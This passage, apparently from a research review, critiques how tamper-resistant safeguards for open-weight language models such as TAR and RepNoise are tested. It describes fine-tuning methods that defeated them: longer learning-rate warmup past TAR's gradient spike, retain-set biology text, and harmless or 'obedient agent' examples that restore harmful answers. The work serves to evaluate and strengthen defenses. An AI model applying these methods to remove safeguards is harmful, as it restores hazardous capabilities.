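| Learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Batch size | 4 | 4 | 4 |
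| LoRA | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 24 | 24 |

Twenty of the 26 biosecurity attacks train on the Pile passages that the simulated attacks also used. Two of these change only the length, and the other 18 change the training configuration. Only one attack in the suite has a separation of two, because it combines a lower learning rate with warmup.

The 20 attacks do not reach even the smallest grade of separation for data. The simulated attacks and the tamper-resistance loss together used all 7,558 samples in the Pile forget set. A test attack of 500 steps at a batch size of 64 processes 32,000 samples, so it goes through the whole set more than four times. These attacks can show that the defense withstands a different optimizer or schedule, but not that it withstands different text.

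That evidence comes from two attacks on a dataset of 598,933 hazardous-biology samples that TAR did not train on. Both use AdamW, full-parameter updates, the familiar batch size and two learning rates, and no warmup. The two LoRA attacks use the Pile passages. No attack in the suite combines unseen text with LoRA, although an attacker who gathers their own data and has limited hardware would probably choose that combination.

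The suite contains four arrangements of text, four optimizers, three learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes and two update types. These allow 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 864 different attacks, of which the developers ran 26, or 3%. Nobody needs to run all 864, some of which make little technical sense. But nearly all of the 26 differ from a training attack in only one setting, so they are not spread across the range of possible attacks.

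An attack can also be held out for one defense but not for another in the same comparison. The dataset held out from TAR's training is identical to the biosecurity forget set published with the WMDP benchmark, and Tamirisa and colleagues used the published WMDP data to train RMU, their main baseline. The two "unseen" attacks therefore reuse text that RMU was trained to suppress. This probably does not explain TAR's advantage, since RMU includes no tamper-resistance training and also failed against most of the other attacks. But evaluators who compare several defenses have to work out how separate the attacks are from each defense's training data.

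### The chemical, cyber and refusal suites

The chemical and cyber suites contain no unseen dataset. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that they could not obtain held-out data of equally high quality for those subjects. This is understandable, because hazardous chemistry text is hard to collect and risky to share, and their chemical forget set is private. An earlier version of the paper reported that TAR resisted 23 of 24 chemical attacks and 21 of 24 cyber attacks. These counts are evidence that TAR resists new training configurations and longer training, but they don't measure its resistance to an attacker who trains on different text.

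The chemical suite is also closer to its training attacks than the biosecurity suite is to its own. The nine chemical training attacks already include retain-set text alone and the lower learning rate, so test attacks that count as new for biosecurity are only longer runs of a training attack in the chemical suite. As a result, five of the 24 chemical attacks have a separation of zero.

For refusals, TAR trains against three attacks that use the rejected replies in Anthropic-HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The suite's five test attacks all use smaller batches and a different dataset, ToxicDPO, a set of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. Three also use a new learning rate, and one of those three adds warmup. Every test attack therefore has a separation of at least two, and one reaches four.

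TAR did much worse on this suite than on the knowledge-restriction suites. Greater separation may be part of the reason, but there are other possible explanations. Refusals are easier to undo than missing knowledge, and the developers trained the refusal model for 100 rounds instead of 750, with a much lower weight on tamper resistance. Separating these explanations would require attacking the refusal model with held-out conversations from Anthropic-HH-RLHF and comparing the results. Even this suite leaves out LoRA and uses a single optimizer.

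### A data loader that repeated training orders

Tables of settings describe the attacks evaluators meant to run. Faults in the code or data can reduce the separation without appearing in those tables. Tamirisa and colleagues disclose two such faults.

The first fault was in the data loader, the program that shuffles the examples and passes them to the trainer in batches. Because of it, the test attacks used only shuffling orders that also appeared in the training attacks. The defense had therefore already trained against the sequences in which the test attacks presented their examples, even though those attacks nominally had their own randomness.

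The order matters because each update starts from the weights that the previous updates produced. If g is the gradient, η the learning rate and B_t the batch at step t, a plain gradient attack computes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g(\theta_t;B_t)$$

and two runs with the same examples in a different order pass through different weights. TAR trains against points along such paths, so it could learn to block the particular paths it meets. A simulated attack covers only 64 steps, which limits how much of a longer attack the defense can have met before. However, the opening steps, where TAR's gradients spike, seem to matter a great deal.

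A real attacker would almost never repeat a training order by accident, because even a few thousand examples can be ordered in more ways than anyone could simulate. The fault made the test easier for the safeguard to withstand than any realistic attack. It may also help explain why attacks were much more successful when Qi and colleagues reran three of TAR's published configurations with new random seeds, though how much it contributed is uncertain because the model and code versions also differed.

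The February 2025 version corrects the results and shortens the attacks to 500 steps. The earlier version's attacks lasted 1,000 steps, except for two of 5,000 on the unseen dataset. Whatever the reason for the change, 500 steps is the point after which the developers' own reshuffled runs began to diverge. TAR's average biosecurity accuracy after the attacks rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, despite the shorter attacks. RMU's rose from 57.7% to 64.9%, so TAR kept its lead. The model, the suite and the code all changed between the two versions, so the difference in results does not measure the effect of the fault.

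### Forget-set material in the retain set

The second fault was contamination in the instruction-following part of the retain set, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced on 14 October 2024 in *tamper-resistance*, the project's code repository. According to Qi and colleagues, the set contained many biology-related examples. The developers removed them, trained a new model, TAR-Bio-v2, and asked evaluators to use it instead.

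When the retain set contains forget-set material, the defense trains the model toward contradictory goals. One part of the training loss pushes the model to lose its knowledge of a subject, such as biology, while the retain loss pushes it to keep predicting text on that subject normally. The overlap also makes some test attacks harder to interpret. An attack with retain-set text is supposed to test whether harmless training can restore suppressed knowledge. If that text includes forget-set material, a successful attack may show only that training on biology text restores biology knowledge.

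Unlike the data-loader fault, this one probably weakened the defense. The first model still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to lack. Testing it in a chat format revealed this knowledge, but the standard test format did not. TAR-Bio-v2 no longer had that weakness.

Correcting the contamination made the model worse at discussing ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the perplexity of the answers, meaning how improbable the text was according to another language model, GPT-2. Fluent text has low perplexity. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for TAR-Bio-v2, and many of TAR-Bio-v2's answers were nonsense. Some of the first model's apparent ability to suppress hazardous biology while still discussing ordinary biology may therefore have come from the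 contaminating examples.

The forget and retain sets would be hard to separate perfectly in any case. The developers took both the Pile forget set and most of the biology text in the retain set from one biology-related part of the Pile. They used a language model to label each of 49,984 samples as cell biology or not, then put the 7,558 positive samples in the forget set and the other 42,426 in the retain set. Any mislabelled sample therefore went into the wrong set.

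### When a test attack becomes a development attack

Reusing test attacks during development can reduce the separation between development and testing, even when the code and data have no faults. Tamirisa and colleagues write that they settled on many of their attacks during early experiments and added others over time, when they found "attacks that broke intermediate versions of our method". The documented case of reuse is retain-then-forget, which ended up in both A_train and A_test. The published tables do not show when the other attacks were added.

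An attack can also shape a defense without being in A_train, when a developer tunes the defense's settings against it. Tamirisa and colleagues compare two weights for the tamper-resistance loss by their average result over all the test attacks. If they chose the final weight on that basis, every attack in the suite helped shape the defense. The suite would then be a development set, used to choose between versions, and its results would no longer estimate how the defense will do against new attacks.

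Statisticians have studied the same problem with ordinary data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that an analyst who repeatedly checks a holdout set, and uses each result to choose the next attempt, can easily overfit to that set. It proposes an algorithm that controls what the analyst learns from each check, so that the set stays valid for many more checks.

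In practice, reusing a test set has sometimes done surprisingly little harm. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) discusses ImageNet, a benchmark for image classifiers. Researchers had published hundreds of results on its 50,000 test images and had probably tested classifiers on them thousands of times, yet the best classifiers still did well on newly collected images. A developer could reasonably ask why reusing a suite of attacks would do more harm.

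One reason is size. Suppose an evaluator tests k models, all chosen in advance, on n independently drawn cases scored between 0 and 1. With 95% probability, every measured average lies within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

of the true average for its model. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, ε is about 0.01, or one percentage point. For 20 versions of a defense and 26 attacks, it is about 0.36. This is a guarantee against bad luck, and the actual error could be much smaller. Still, a suite of 26 attacks gives very little protection against choosing a version that happens to suit it, and the formula flatters the suite, because its attacks are close relatives of one another and developers do not choose all their versions in advance.

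When developers of tamper-resistant safeguards train against an attack that broke the previous version, they do something close to adding misclassified test images to a classifier's training data. ImageNet researchers don't do this, though they may adjust a classifier after seeing its test score.

Tamirisa and colleagues have good reasons for working this way. They argue that extensive stress testing is critical for confidence in a safeguard, and that the number and strength of the attacks a defense withstands measure progress from one version to the next. A team that didn't use a successful attack to improve its defense would release a weaker one just to keep that attack held out. The patch against retain-then-forget also helped against other attacks. The developers reported the LoRA attacks that TAR had failed to stop and kept them in the suite.

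The argument justifies using successful attacks to improve the defense, but not counting them as held out afterwards. The earlier version of the paper suggests that future work could easily patch the weakness to LoRA in the same way. If a developer does so, LoRA with those settings becomes a training attack, and the evaluator needs another attack to test whether the patch protects against anything else.

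Developers of open-weight models can attack and repair a model as many times as they like before release, but the released weights then have to withstand attacks from people who took no part in that testing. A software company can limit the damage from a test suite that lags behind attackers by sending its customers an update when it learns of a new attack, but model developers cannot update weights that people have already downloaded.

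## Changing the training data

The training text is the hardest part of a fine-tuning attack for defenders to predict. Defenders usually simulate attacks with a few datasets, but an attacker can use textbooks, research papers, chat transcripts or harmless text. An attacker can also translate or restyle the defenders' data, which changes its form more than its content.

### How a defense can depend on particular text

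Let D be the attacker's text and Q be text that tests the suppressed capability, such as correct answers to biosecurity questions. Write g_D and g_Q for the gradients of the model's loss on each. One small gradient step on D, with learning rate η, changes the loss on Q by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\theta-\eta\,g_D)-\mathcal{L}_Q(\theta)\ \approx\ -\eta\; g_Q\cdot g_D$$

If the dot product is positive, training on D also makes the model better at Q, which restores the capability. A defense that simulates attacks with D can push this product toward zero, or make steps on D damage the model. But the success of an attack with a different dataset, D′, depends on g_Q · g_D′, which the defense's training loss does not include.

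The protection carries over to D′ if the defense has weakened the capability itself, but it may not if the model has only learned to produce useless output on text that resembles D in vocabulary, passage length or layout. Both kinds of model score well against the training attacks. The approximation covers one small step, while real attacks take hundreds, so it explains why the protection could depend on the text but not how strong that dependence would be.

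TAR scores each simulated attack on reserved text, which guards against dependence on particular passages but not on the style of a dataset.

The original test of RepNoise lacked even this separation. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test examples also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. This overlap could bias the result either way, because both the defender and the attacker trained on test questions.

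Qi's team then built an attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between the two or with the defense's training data. Both sets came from BeaverTails, a family of harmful questions and answers that RepNoise had also used. On this cleaner test, the RepNoise model was about as harmful after the attack as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. It had also failed on the overlapping data when the team used its own training code, so the overlap alone does not explain the original result.

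### A different harmful dataset

The data changed more for the refusal version of TAR. Its simulated attacks used replies from Anthropic-HH-RLHF, while its test attacks used conversations from Toxic-DPO. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five test attacks, each making ten passes through the 541 conversations. They then tried a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on refusal.

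| Model | Jailbreak success before attack | Average after five attacks | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 57.8 |
| R2D2 | 25.0% | 78.3% | 53.3 |
| RepNoise | 18.8% | 74.5% | 55.7 |
| Representation Rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 83.4 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 32.5 |

R2D2 trains a model against optimized jailbreak prompts, and Representation Rerouting trains a model so that its activations on harmful requests move away from their original direction. R2D2 and RepNoise start from other base models, so the fairest comparison is among the remaining three, which all build on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

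TAR had the lowest jailbreak success rate after the attacks, at 63.9%, but this was only 8.6 points below the rate for ordinary refusal training. The rise in the last column makes TAR's advantage look larger, partly because jailbreaks already worked on TAR more than twice as often as on the ordinary model before the attacks. An attacker cares about the final rate, and most jailbreak attempts on TAR succeeded. Representation Rerouting was the safest model before the attacks and the least safe afterwards, so its score before fine-tuning did not predict its durability.

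TAR's training curves allow a rough comparison with the familiar data. By the end of defensive training, the model preferred a refusal to a harmful reply in nearly every Anthropic-HH-RLHF test pair, at every point along the simulated attacks. But the same defense let most jailbreaks through after fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO.

The contrast is consistent with a defense that depends on the text it was trained on, but the two measurements differ. Ranking a refusal above one given harmful reply is easier than refusing a jailbreak prompt, and TAR already failed to refuse almost a third of the jailbreak prompts before the attacks. A simulated attack processed 4,096 examples and a Toxic-DPO attack a similar number, about 5,410 counting repeats, but the Toxic-DPO attacks used smaller batches and so updated the weights more often, about 170 to 340 times compared with 64.

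After the defensive training, the developers also fine-tuned the refusal model on ordinary instructions for another 100 steps to make it more useful. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals, so this step may have removed some protection before the test began. The paper does not report jailbreak success without this step.

### An unseen biology corpus

For hazardous knowledge, the main test with new text uses the large biology corpus that TAR never trained on. The two attacks that use this corpus each process only about 5% of it, so they don't need to repeat any text, unlike the attacks that use the Pile passages.

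Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR's accuracy as near chance after nearly all the biosecurity attacks. In the first version of their paper, they also reported strong resistance to 5,000-step attacks on "completely held-out data", although the data loader was repeating training orders at the time. The tests in which longer simulated attacks gave longer protection also used held-out biology text. But those tests measured the attacker's loss, and Tamirisa and colleagues caution that a falling loss does not always mean WMDP accuracy has recovered.

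The average of 35.2% over the biosecurity suite is a poor measure of resistance to attacks that use this corpus, since they make up only two of the 26. An evaluator who wants to show resistance to new text should therefore report those two attacks separately.

TAR does better with new biology text than with new refusal data, plausibly because its forget set covers cell biology broadly. The corrected model struggles even with harmless biology questions, and a defense that suppresses so much biology is likely to resist fine-tuning on a new biology corpus too. Harmful requests range from fraud to violence and have no comparable shared vocabulary, so a refusal defense probably has less to generalize from.

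### Harmless examples that restore harmful answers

An attacker may not need harmful text to undo a safeguard. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model separately on two sets of 100 harmless examples, and each set largely restored the model's harmful answers on three benchmarks.

One set trained the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent". Its requests were ordinary, but every reply began by agreeing to help. The other set contained 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Qi's team selected them with a method by He and colleagues that looks for the harmless examples that produce activations in the model most similar to those produced by harmful examples.

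He et al. found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on 100 examples chosen by such similarity made it comply with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. The selected examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. The method selects harmless examples with a large g_Q · g_D′, so screening a dataset for dangerous content would not catch them.

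The attacks with harmless data used an amount of computation within the range that RepNoise's developers had already tested. By Qi's estimate, training on either harmless dataset took between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 4.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. RepNoise's own test attacks took about 0.9 × 10¹⁶ operations with 1,000 harmful examples and 9 × 10¹⁶ with 10,000.

Qi's team asked the test questions in the prompt format of each harmless dataset, so the change of format may account for some of the recovery. Attackers also control the format, so this matters more for explaining the recovery than for judging the safeguard's security.

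TAR also lost its protection without any fine-tuning on the forget set. Qi's team fine-tuned the TAR model for 1,000 steps on biology passages from TAR's retain set. This largely restored the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions, both with TAR's official code and with the team's own code.

The attack also used a gentler learning-rate schedule than TAR's developers had tried, so the new result did not come from the data alone. Fine-tuning on the forget set with the same schedule also succeeded. The schedule probably got the attack past the instability that TAR creates in the first few steps, after which training on the retain set was enough for the attack to succeed.

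TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, got a different result in their own test with harmless data. They fine-tuned two TAR models on economics text to see whether ordinary users could still adapt them.

| Accuracy | Before economics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity model, economics questions | 59.7% | 64.7% |
| Biosecurity model, biosecurity questions | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Chemical model, economics questions | 58.6% | 62.8% |
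| Chemical model, chemical security questions | 28.4% | 27.5% |

Both models learned economics and stayed near chance on hazardous knowledge. However, the learning rate was a tenth of that in Qi's attack, and economics is much further from biosecurity than the retain set is. The experiment shows that a user can adapt the model gently without accidentally removing the safeguard. It is still unknown whether economics text would restore hazardous knowledge under a stronger attack.

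### Was the knowledge hidden or removed?

If a defense has truly removed a capability, fine-tuning on data that contains no information about it should not bring it back. Harmless data did bring it back in both RepNoise and TAR, so Qi and colleagues conclude that the information may still have been in the weights. They cite Łucki and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in other unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of models treated with RMU.

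The argument is valid only if the fine-tuning data contains nothing that teaches the capability. This is easy to accept for RepNoise, because a hundred ordinary instructions cannot supply the content of harmful answers on many different subjects, so that content must already have been in the model.

TAR's retain set is a weaker case because its passages come from the same biology-related part of the Pile as the forget set. Some of them may help with WMDP questions, even though Qi's team describes the data as irrelevant to biological weapons.

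A less publicized result from the same experiments gives better evidence. Under some settings and random seeds, fine-tuning the biosecurity version of TAR on biology text also restored its accuracy on the chemical and cybersecurity questions. Biology text might teach a model some chemistry, but it can hardly teach it about software vulnerabilities, so at least the cybersecurity knowledge must have survived the defense.

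This does not prove that the biosecurity knowledge survived, because TAR's biosecurity training never targeted cybersecurity. The lower cybersecurity score was a side effect, and fine-tuning may only have repaired general damage to the model. That damage was considerable. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and many answers were garbled. But general damage cannot explain the whole loss in biosecurity, because the model could still answer multiple-choice questions on most subjects (it scored 55.0% on MMLU, down from 65.7%) while doing little better than chance on biosecurity.

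The way to settle the question is to give the same harmless training to a model that never had the knowledge. Let a_def be the defended model's accuracy after harmless training, a_ign the accuracy of the ignorant model after the same training, and a_full the accuracy of the undefended model. The share of the capability that the defense had only hidden is then at least roughly

$$h=\frac{a_{\text{def}}-a_{\text{ign}}}{a_{\text{full}}-a_{\text{ign}}}$$

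If both models improve equally, they learned the answers from the training text, and h is zero. If only the defended model improves, it had the knowledge before the defense was applied. A low h does not prove that the defense removed the knowledge, because different harmless text might have restored more of it.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made this kind of comparison with image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They used unlearning methods to make a classifier forget particular training images, which lowered its accuracy on those images to around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images, raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. These figures put h close to 1, so the unlearning had hidden nearly everything it appeared to remove.

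Forgetting individual images is a narrower task than forgetting a scientific field, and the classifier still had to recognize the categories the forgotten images belonged to. We therefore cannot infer from this result how much knowledge TAR had hidden. But it shows that training on a retain set can restore knowledge the set does not contain, which is the step in Qi's argument that seemed most doubtful for TAR.

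An attacker would need hazardous text to restore knowledge that a safeguard has removed, but a public dataset of ordinary instructions may be enough to recover knowledge that is only hidden. In the second case, keeping hazardous text off the internet offers no protection, and a test suite that contains only harmful datasets would miss the attack.

### Filtering, where there are no training attacks

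Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from learning hazardous knowledge, so that there is none to suppress later. *Deep Ignorance* takes this approach and simulates no attacks, so A_train is empty and there is no closest training attack to compare a test attack with. Every fine-tuning attack is literally held out because of the method, but this does not make the test any harder.

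The filter takes over the role that the training attacks play in TAR, because it decides which text the defense covers. An evaluator can therefore describe attack text by its relation to the filter:

- Text that the filter would remove supplies what the model is missing. It tests how much teaching an ignorant model needs.
- Hazardous text that the filter would let through may resemble passages already in the pretraining data. It tests whether the filter left gaps on which an attacker can build.
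- Harmless text should restore nothing if the filter worked. Recovery here would suggest that the model had learned the subject from passages the filter missed.

The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* mainly address the first of these cases. The team pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then fine-tuned them on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining, and the team saw no loss of unrelated capabilities.

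These attacks were large for the field. TAR's 500-step attacks on unseen biology text processed at most about 8 million tokens, because each passage was limited to 256 tokens, so the largest attack on the filtered models used more than 36 times as much text. That attack also used data about the subject that the filter had targeted. In terms of training data, a filtered model that withstands it has passed a harder test than any in TAR's suite.

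This result is evidence that the retain-set attack did not teach TAR's model biosecurity from nothing, but it doesn't settle the question. A model without this knowledge withstood 300 million tokens of relevant text, while the retain-set attack probably processed about 50 million, judging by the compute it used. However, TAR's model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had much more pretraining, which may help it learn a neighbouring subject faster.

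Results with another filtered model also weaken the comparison. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, 100,000 tokens of medical text undid the filtering, whereas the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 3,000 times as many tokens. The two projects used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so the figures do not contradict each other. Medicine may be easier to relearn because a filter would struggle to remove all the ordinary writing about health and the body that overlaps with it.

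*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* also addresses the difference between removing knowledge and preventing its return. Even a model with none of the target knowledge can learn it, and how fast it learns depends on the related knowledge that remains. A useful result for a filtered model therefore includes how much text of a given kind restores the capability. An attacker would need to know this amount, and it is missing from a result that shows only that the model resisted fine-tuning on a particular dataset.

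## Optimizers, learning-rate schedules and length of training

Two attacks that train on the same text can produce different weights, because the optimizer and learning-rate schedule affect how the weights change during training. A defense that simulates attacks protects the weights along the paths those attacks take. Changing the optimizer, learning rate or number of steps tests whether the protection extends to other paths.

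### How far an attack can move the weights

With the simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a gradient ten times as large produces a step ten times as large. AdamW, the optimizer in all of TAR's simulated attacks, rescales the gradient separately for each weight:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}+\lambda\theta_t\right)$$

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, m_t is a running average of recent gradients and v_t is a running average of their squares. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and the λ term shrinks the weights slightly. Because √v_t is about as large as the recent gradients themselves, the fraction usually lies between −1 and 1. Each weight then moves by at most about η_t per step, however large the gradient is. Leaving out the shrinkage, the distance a weight can travel in a run of T steps is roughly limited by the sum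 of the learning rates:

$$|\theta_T-\theta_0|\ \lesssim\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

TAR's simulated attacks for biosecurity last 64 steps and can move a weight by at most 0.0013 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.0026 at 4 × 10⁻⁵. A 500-step test attack at the higher rate can move a weight almost eight times as far, to 0.02. But the suite also includes 500-step attacks at 2 × 10⁻⁶, which can move a weight by only 0.001, so a long attack can stay closer to the released weights than a short one.

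The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights matters as well as the distance. A defense may withstand large changes in the directions its simulated attacks took but fail after a small change in another direction. The learning-rate schedule also affects direction, because each gradient depends on where the previous steps left the weights.

### TAR against unfamiliar optimizers

Tamirisa and colleagues tested three optimizers that TAR's simulated attacks did not use, running two attacks with each. SGD with Nesterov momentum adds up past gradients, so steps in a consistent direction grow larger. Adadelta scales each step by the ratio of recent weight changes to recent gradients. Schedule-free AdamW averages the weights over the course of training instead of lowering the learning rate over time.

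TAR withstood nearly all the attacks in its suites, and its developers do not list changing the optimizer among its weaknesses. This suggests the defense does not depend on the exact update rule it was trained against.

However, the six attacks provide less evidence than their number suggests. Schedule-free AdamW is closely related to the optimizer in the simulated attacks. The other two optimizers, Adadelta and SGD, ran at learning rates suited to AdamW, no higher than 4 × 10⁻⁵. Adadelta's usual multiplier is 1, so at 4 × 10⁻⁵ its steps are 25,000 times smaller than normal. SGD's steps would also be very small. A gradient with a total length of 1, spread over eight billion weights, has a typical size of about 10⁻⁵ per weight. Even with the usual momentum, SGD would then move each weight several thousand times less per step than AdamW at the same learning rate. The very large gradients that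 TAR produces would narrow this gap, but only while they lasted.

An attack with steps this small could fail against any safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues report that the baseline defenses also withstood a small number of attacks, and TAR's resistance to those attacks is weak evidence of its robustness. Few attacks can have failed against RMU, though, since its average accuracy on biosecurity questions rose to 64.9% after the attacks. If all four Adadelta and SGD attacks had left RMU at its starting accuracy of 31.2%, the other 22 would need to average 71%, slightly above the undefended model.

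Hossain and colleagues tested whether a different optimizer makes an attack stronger. They ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdamW, then another 70 in which the search could also choose SGD or AdaFactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory. The best attacks in the second set still used AdamW and reached about the same StrongREJECT score, around 0.63. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the score to about 0.7.

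This result supports AdamW as the default for a test suite. It is weaker evidence about defended models, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has no tamper-resistance training. An optimizer that has no advantage over AdamW on this model might still do better against a defense trained only against AdamW. SGD would also have been at a disadvantage if the search gave it the same range of learning rates as AdamW.

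### Learning rates that are too high or too low

TAR's developers acknowledge that its protection varies under "some out-of-distribution LR attacks", which use learning rates unlike those in training. They probably mean the attacks at 2 × 10⁻⁶, because every other biosecurity attack in the suite reaches one of the two training rates. If so, TAR had trouble with attacks that took smaller steps than the simulated ones and could not have moved the weights any further.

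According to Qi and colleagues, RepNoise's developers mainly tested the defense at three learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, and acknowledged that high rates can still break it. They did not explicitly include this range in their threat model, which describes the attackers a defense is meant to stop. A reader could therefore take the result as a claim about fine-tuning in general, even though the main tests covered rates that differ by less than a factor of three.

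An upper limit on the learning rate is reasonable, because fine-tuning at a high enough rate wrecks any model, and an attacker gains nothing from a model that produces gibberish. Evaluators should set the limit by measuring capability after the attack, on both the defended model and an undefended control. The test should include any rate that breaks the safeguard but leaves the model useful, even if it is higher than most people would choose.

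Low learning rates may favour the attacker against one defense and high rates against another, so evaluators cannot use a single "strongest" rate for every model. Hossain and colleagues search between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, a thousandfold range, while the rates in TAR's biosecurity suite differ by a factor of 20. Their search also chooses between a constant learning rate and one that gradually falls, and among run lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps. It runs 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, so it can find different settings for each defense.

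*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) shows why the learning-rate search has to include the defended model. It describes a defense that makes a model harder to train without making it worse at its normal work. Its developers fine-tuned the locked model and the original at four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. At the highest rate, the original trained normally but training on the locked model diverged. An evaluator who chose that rate by tuning the attack on the original could have concluded that the locked model was impossible to fine-tune.

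At 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ the locked model did learn, but more slowly, and its loss levelled off at a higher value. The gap remained even at the attacker's best rate. It is better evidence for the defense than the divergence, because changing the learning rate, the attacker's most obvious adjustment, does not remove it. Each training step also took longer. The work beyond the forward pass (the calculation that produces the model's predictions) took 6.7 times as long as the forward pass itself, compared with 2.7 times for the original model. However, a sweep over learning rates does not test other changes that can stabilize training, and one of these was decisive for TAR.

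### The gradient spike in TAR

Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient during attacks on TAR's corrected biosecurity model. In two of the attacks from TAR's own evaluation, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspected that these gradients caused large, unintended weight changes that broke the model. If so, the attacks failed because training went wrong at the start, and the knowledge may still have been recoverable.

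To test this, Qi et al. made the start of one of TAR's attacks gentler. They extended its warmup from 30 steps to more than three times that length, followed it with a gradual decay, and left the other settings unchanged. The spike in the loss largely disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly to nearly zero. The original attack's results had varied widely between runs, and it sometimes failed, but the modified attack recovered most of the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions every time.

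The size of the early steps explains why such a small change could matter. With a peak learning rate of η and no warmup, AdamW can move a weight by about 10η in the first ten steps. A 30-step warmup reduces this to about 1.8η, and Qi's longer warmup to about 0.55η. With warmup, the model's weights therefore change much less during the unstable period.

The experiment changed the warmup and the decay together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the final recovery. But the decay starts only after the warmup ends, so it cannot have prevented the spike in the first steps. The recovered accuracy on questions outside the attack's training text is stronger evidence of recovery than the near-zero loss, because the attack went through that text several times and the model could have memorized it.

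AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, which complicates the explanation that large gradients caused large updates. Because of this division, a spike could also stop an attack by shrinking later updates. At AdamW's usual settings, v_t averages squared gradients over about a thousand steps. Suppose the gradients are 100 times their normal size for the first five steps and then return to normal. The optimizer's steps would still be only about 3% of their normal size at step 50 and about 10% at step 500, so the attack would stay slow for hundreds of steps after the gradients had recovered. This is a calculation about the optimizer, not a measurement on TAR, but it shows that a spike in the first few steps can cause a long plateau in the loss.

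The TAR paper explains the plateau differently. In its 1,000-step test, the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about the first 200 steps, as the defense had trained them to do. The paper interprets this as a sign that the training objective works as intended. The two explanations are compatible, since the defense could have achieved high entropy after an attack partly by making the attack unstable. The simulated attacks had no warmup, so all began at their full learning rate, and the training objective did not penalize a defense that worked only against attacks that start this way.

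Qi and colleagues write that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on the instability of fine-tuning". Instability can still offer some protection, because it makes certain attacks unreliable and an inexperienced attacker might give up after a failed run. But anyone watching the loss would see it jump and could try again with learning-rate warmup, a standard option in training software. TAR's evaluation therefore partly measured resistance to badly tuned fine-tuning.

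### Reading the curves of a failed attack

When an attack fails to restore a capability, the final score alone does not show whether the safeguard held or the training run went wrong. The loss on the attack text and the size of the gradient help distinguish the two.

| What happens during the attack | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The loss falls smoothly but the capability does not return | The model learned the attack text without regaining the capability, which is good evidence for the safeguard against this text |
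| The loss jumps in the first steps and stays high, with very large gradients | The run was unstable, and the evaluator should repeat it with a gentler start |
| The loss barely changes and the gradients look normal | The steps may be too small, and the same attack on an undefended control will show whether it works at all |
| The loss stays high under many well-tuned attacks | The defense may really obstruct training, at least within the range of settings tested |

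Glarou and Jaggi found while developing *DETER* that the loss before an attack poorly predicts how durable a safeguard is. In one comparison, they trained models of 113 million parameters with Muon, an optimizer for the large weight matrices inside a network. The ordinary pretraining steps and the steps that suppress medical knowledge either shared the optimizer's running averages or kept separate ones.

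| Optimizer averages | Increase in medical loss before the attack | Fine-tuning needed to catch up with an unfiltered model, relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.47 | 1.66 times |
| Shared | 10.99 | 1.62 times |

With shared averages, medical loss rose more than 20 times as much, but the model was no harder to attack. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. These figures come from a single fine-tuning seed, although two comparisons with AdamW showed the same pattern. For its main results, the team chose the attacker's learning rate and schedule separately for each model, picking those that reached the target loss with the least text. The reported resistance is therefore less likely to be due to a poorly chosen schedule.

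### What happens when the attacker keeps training

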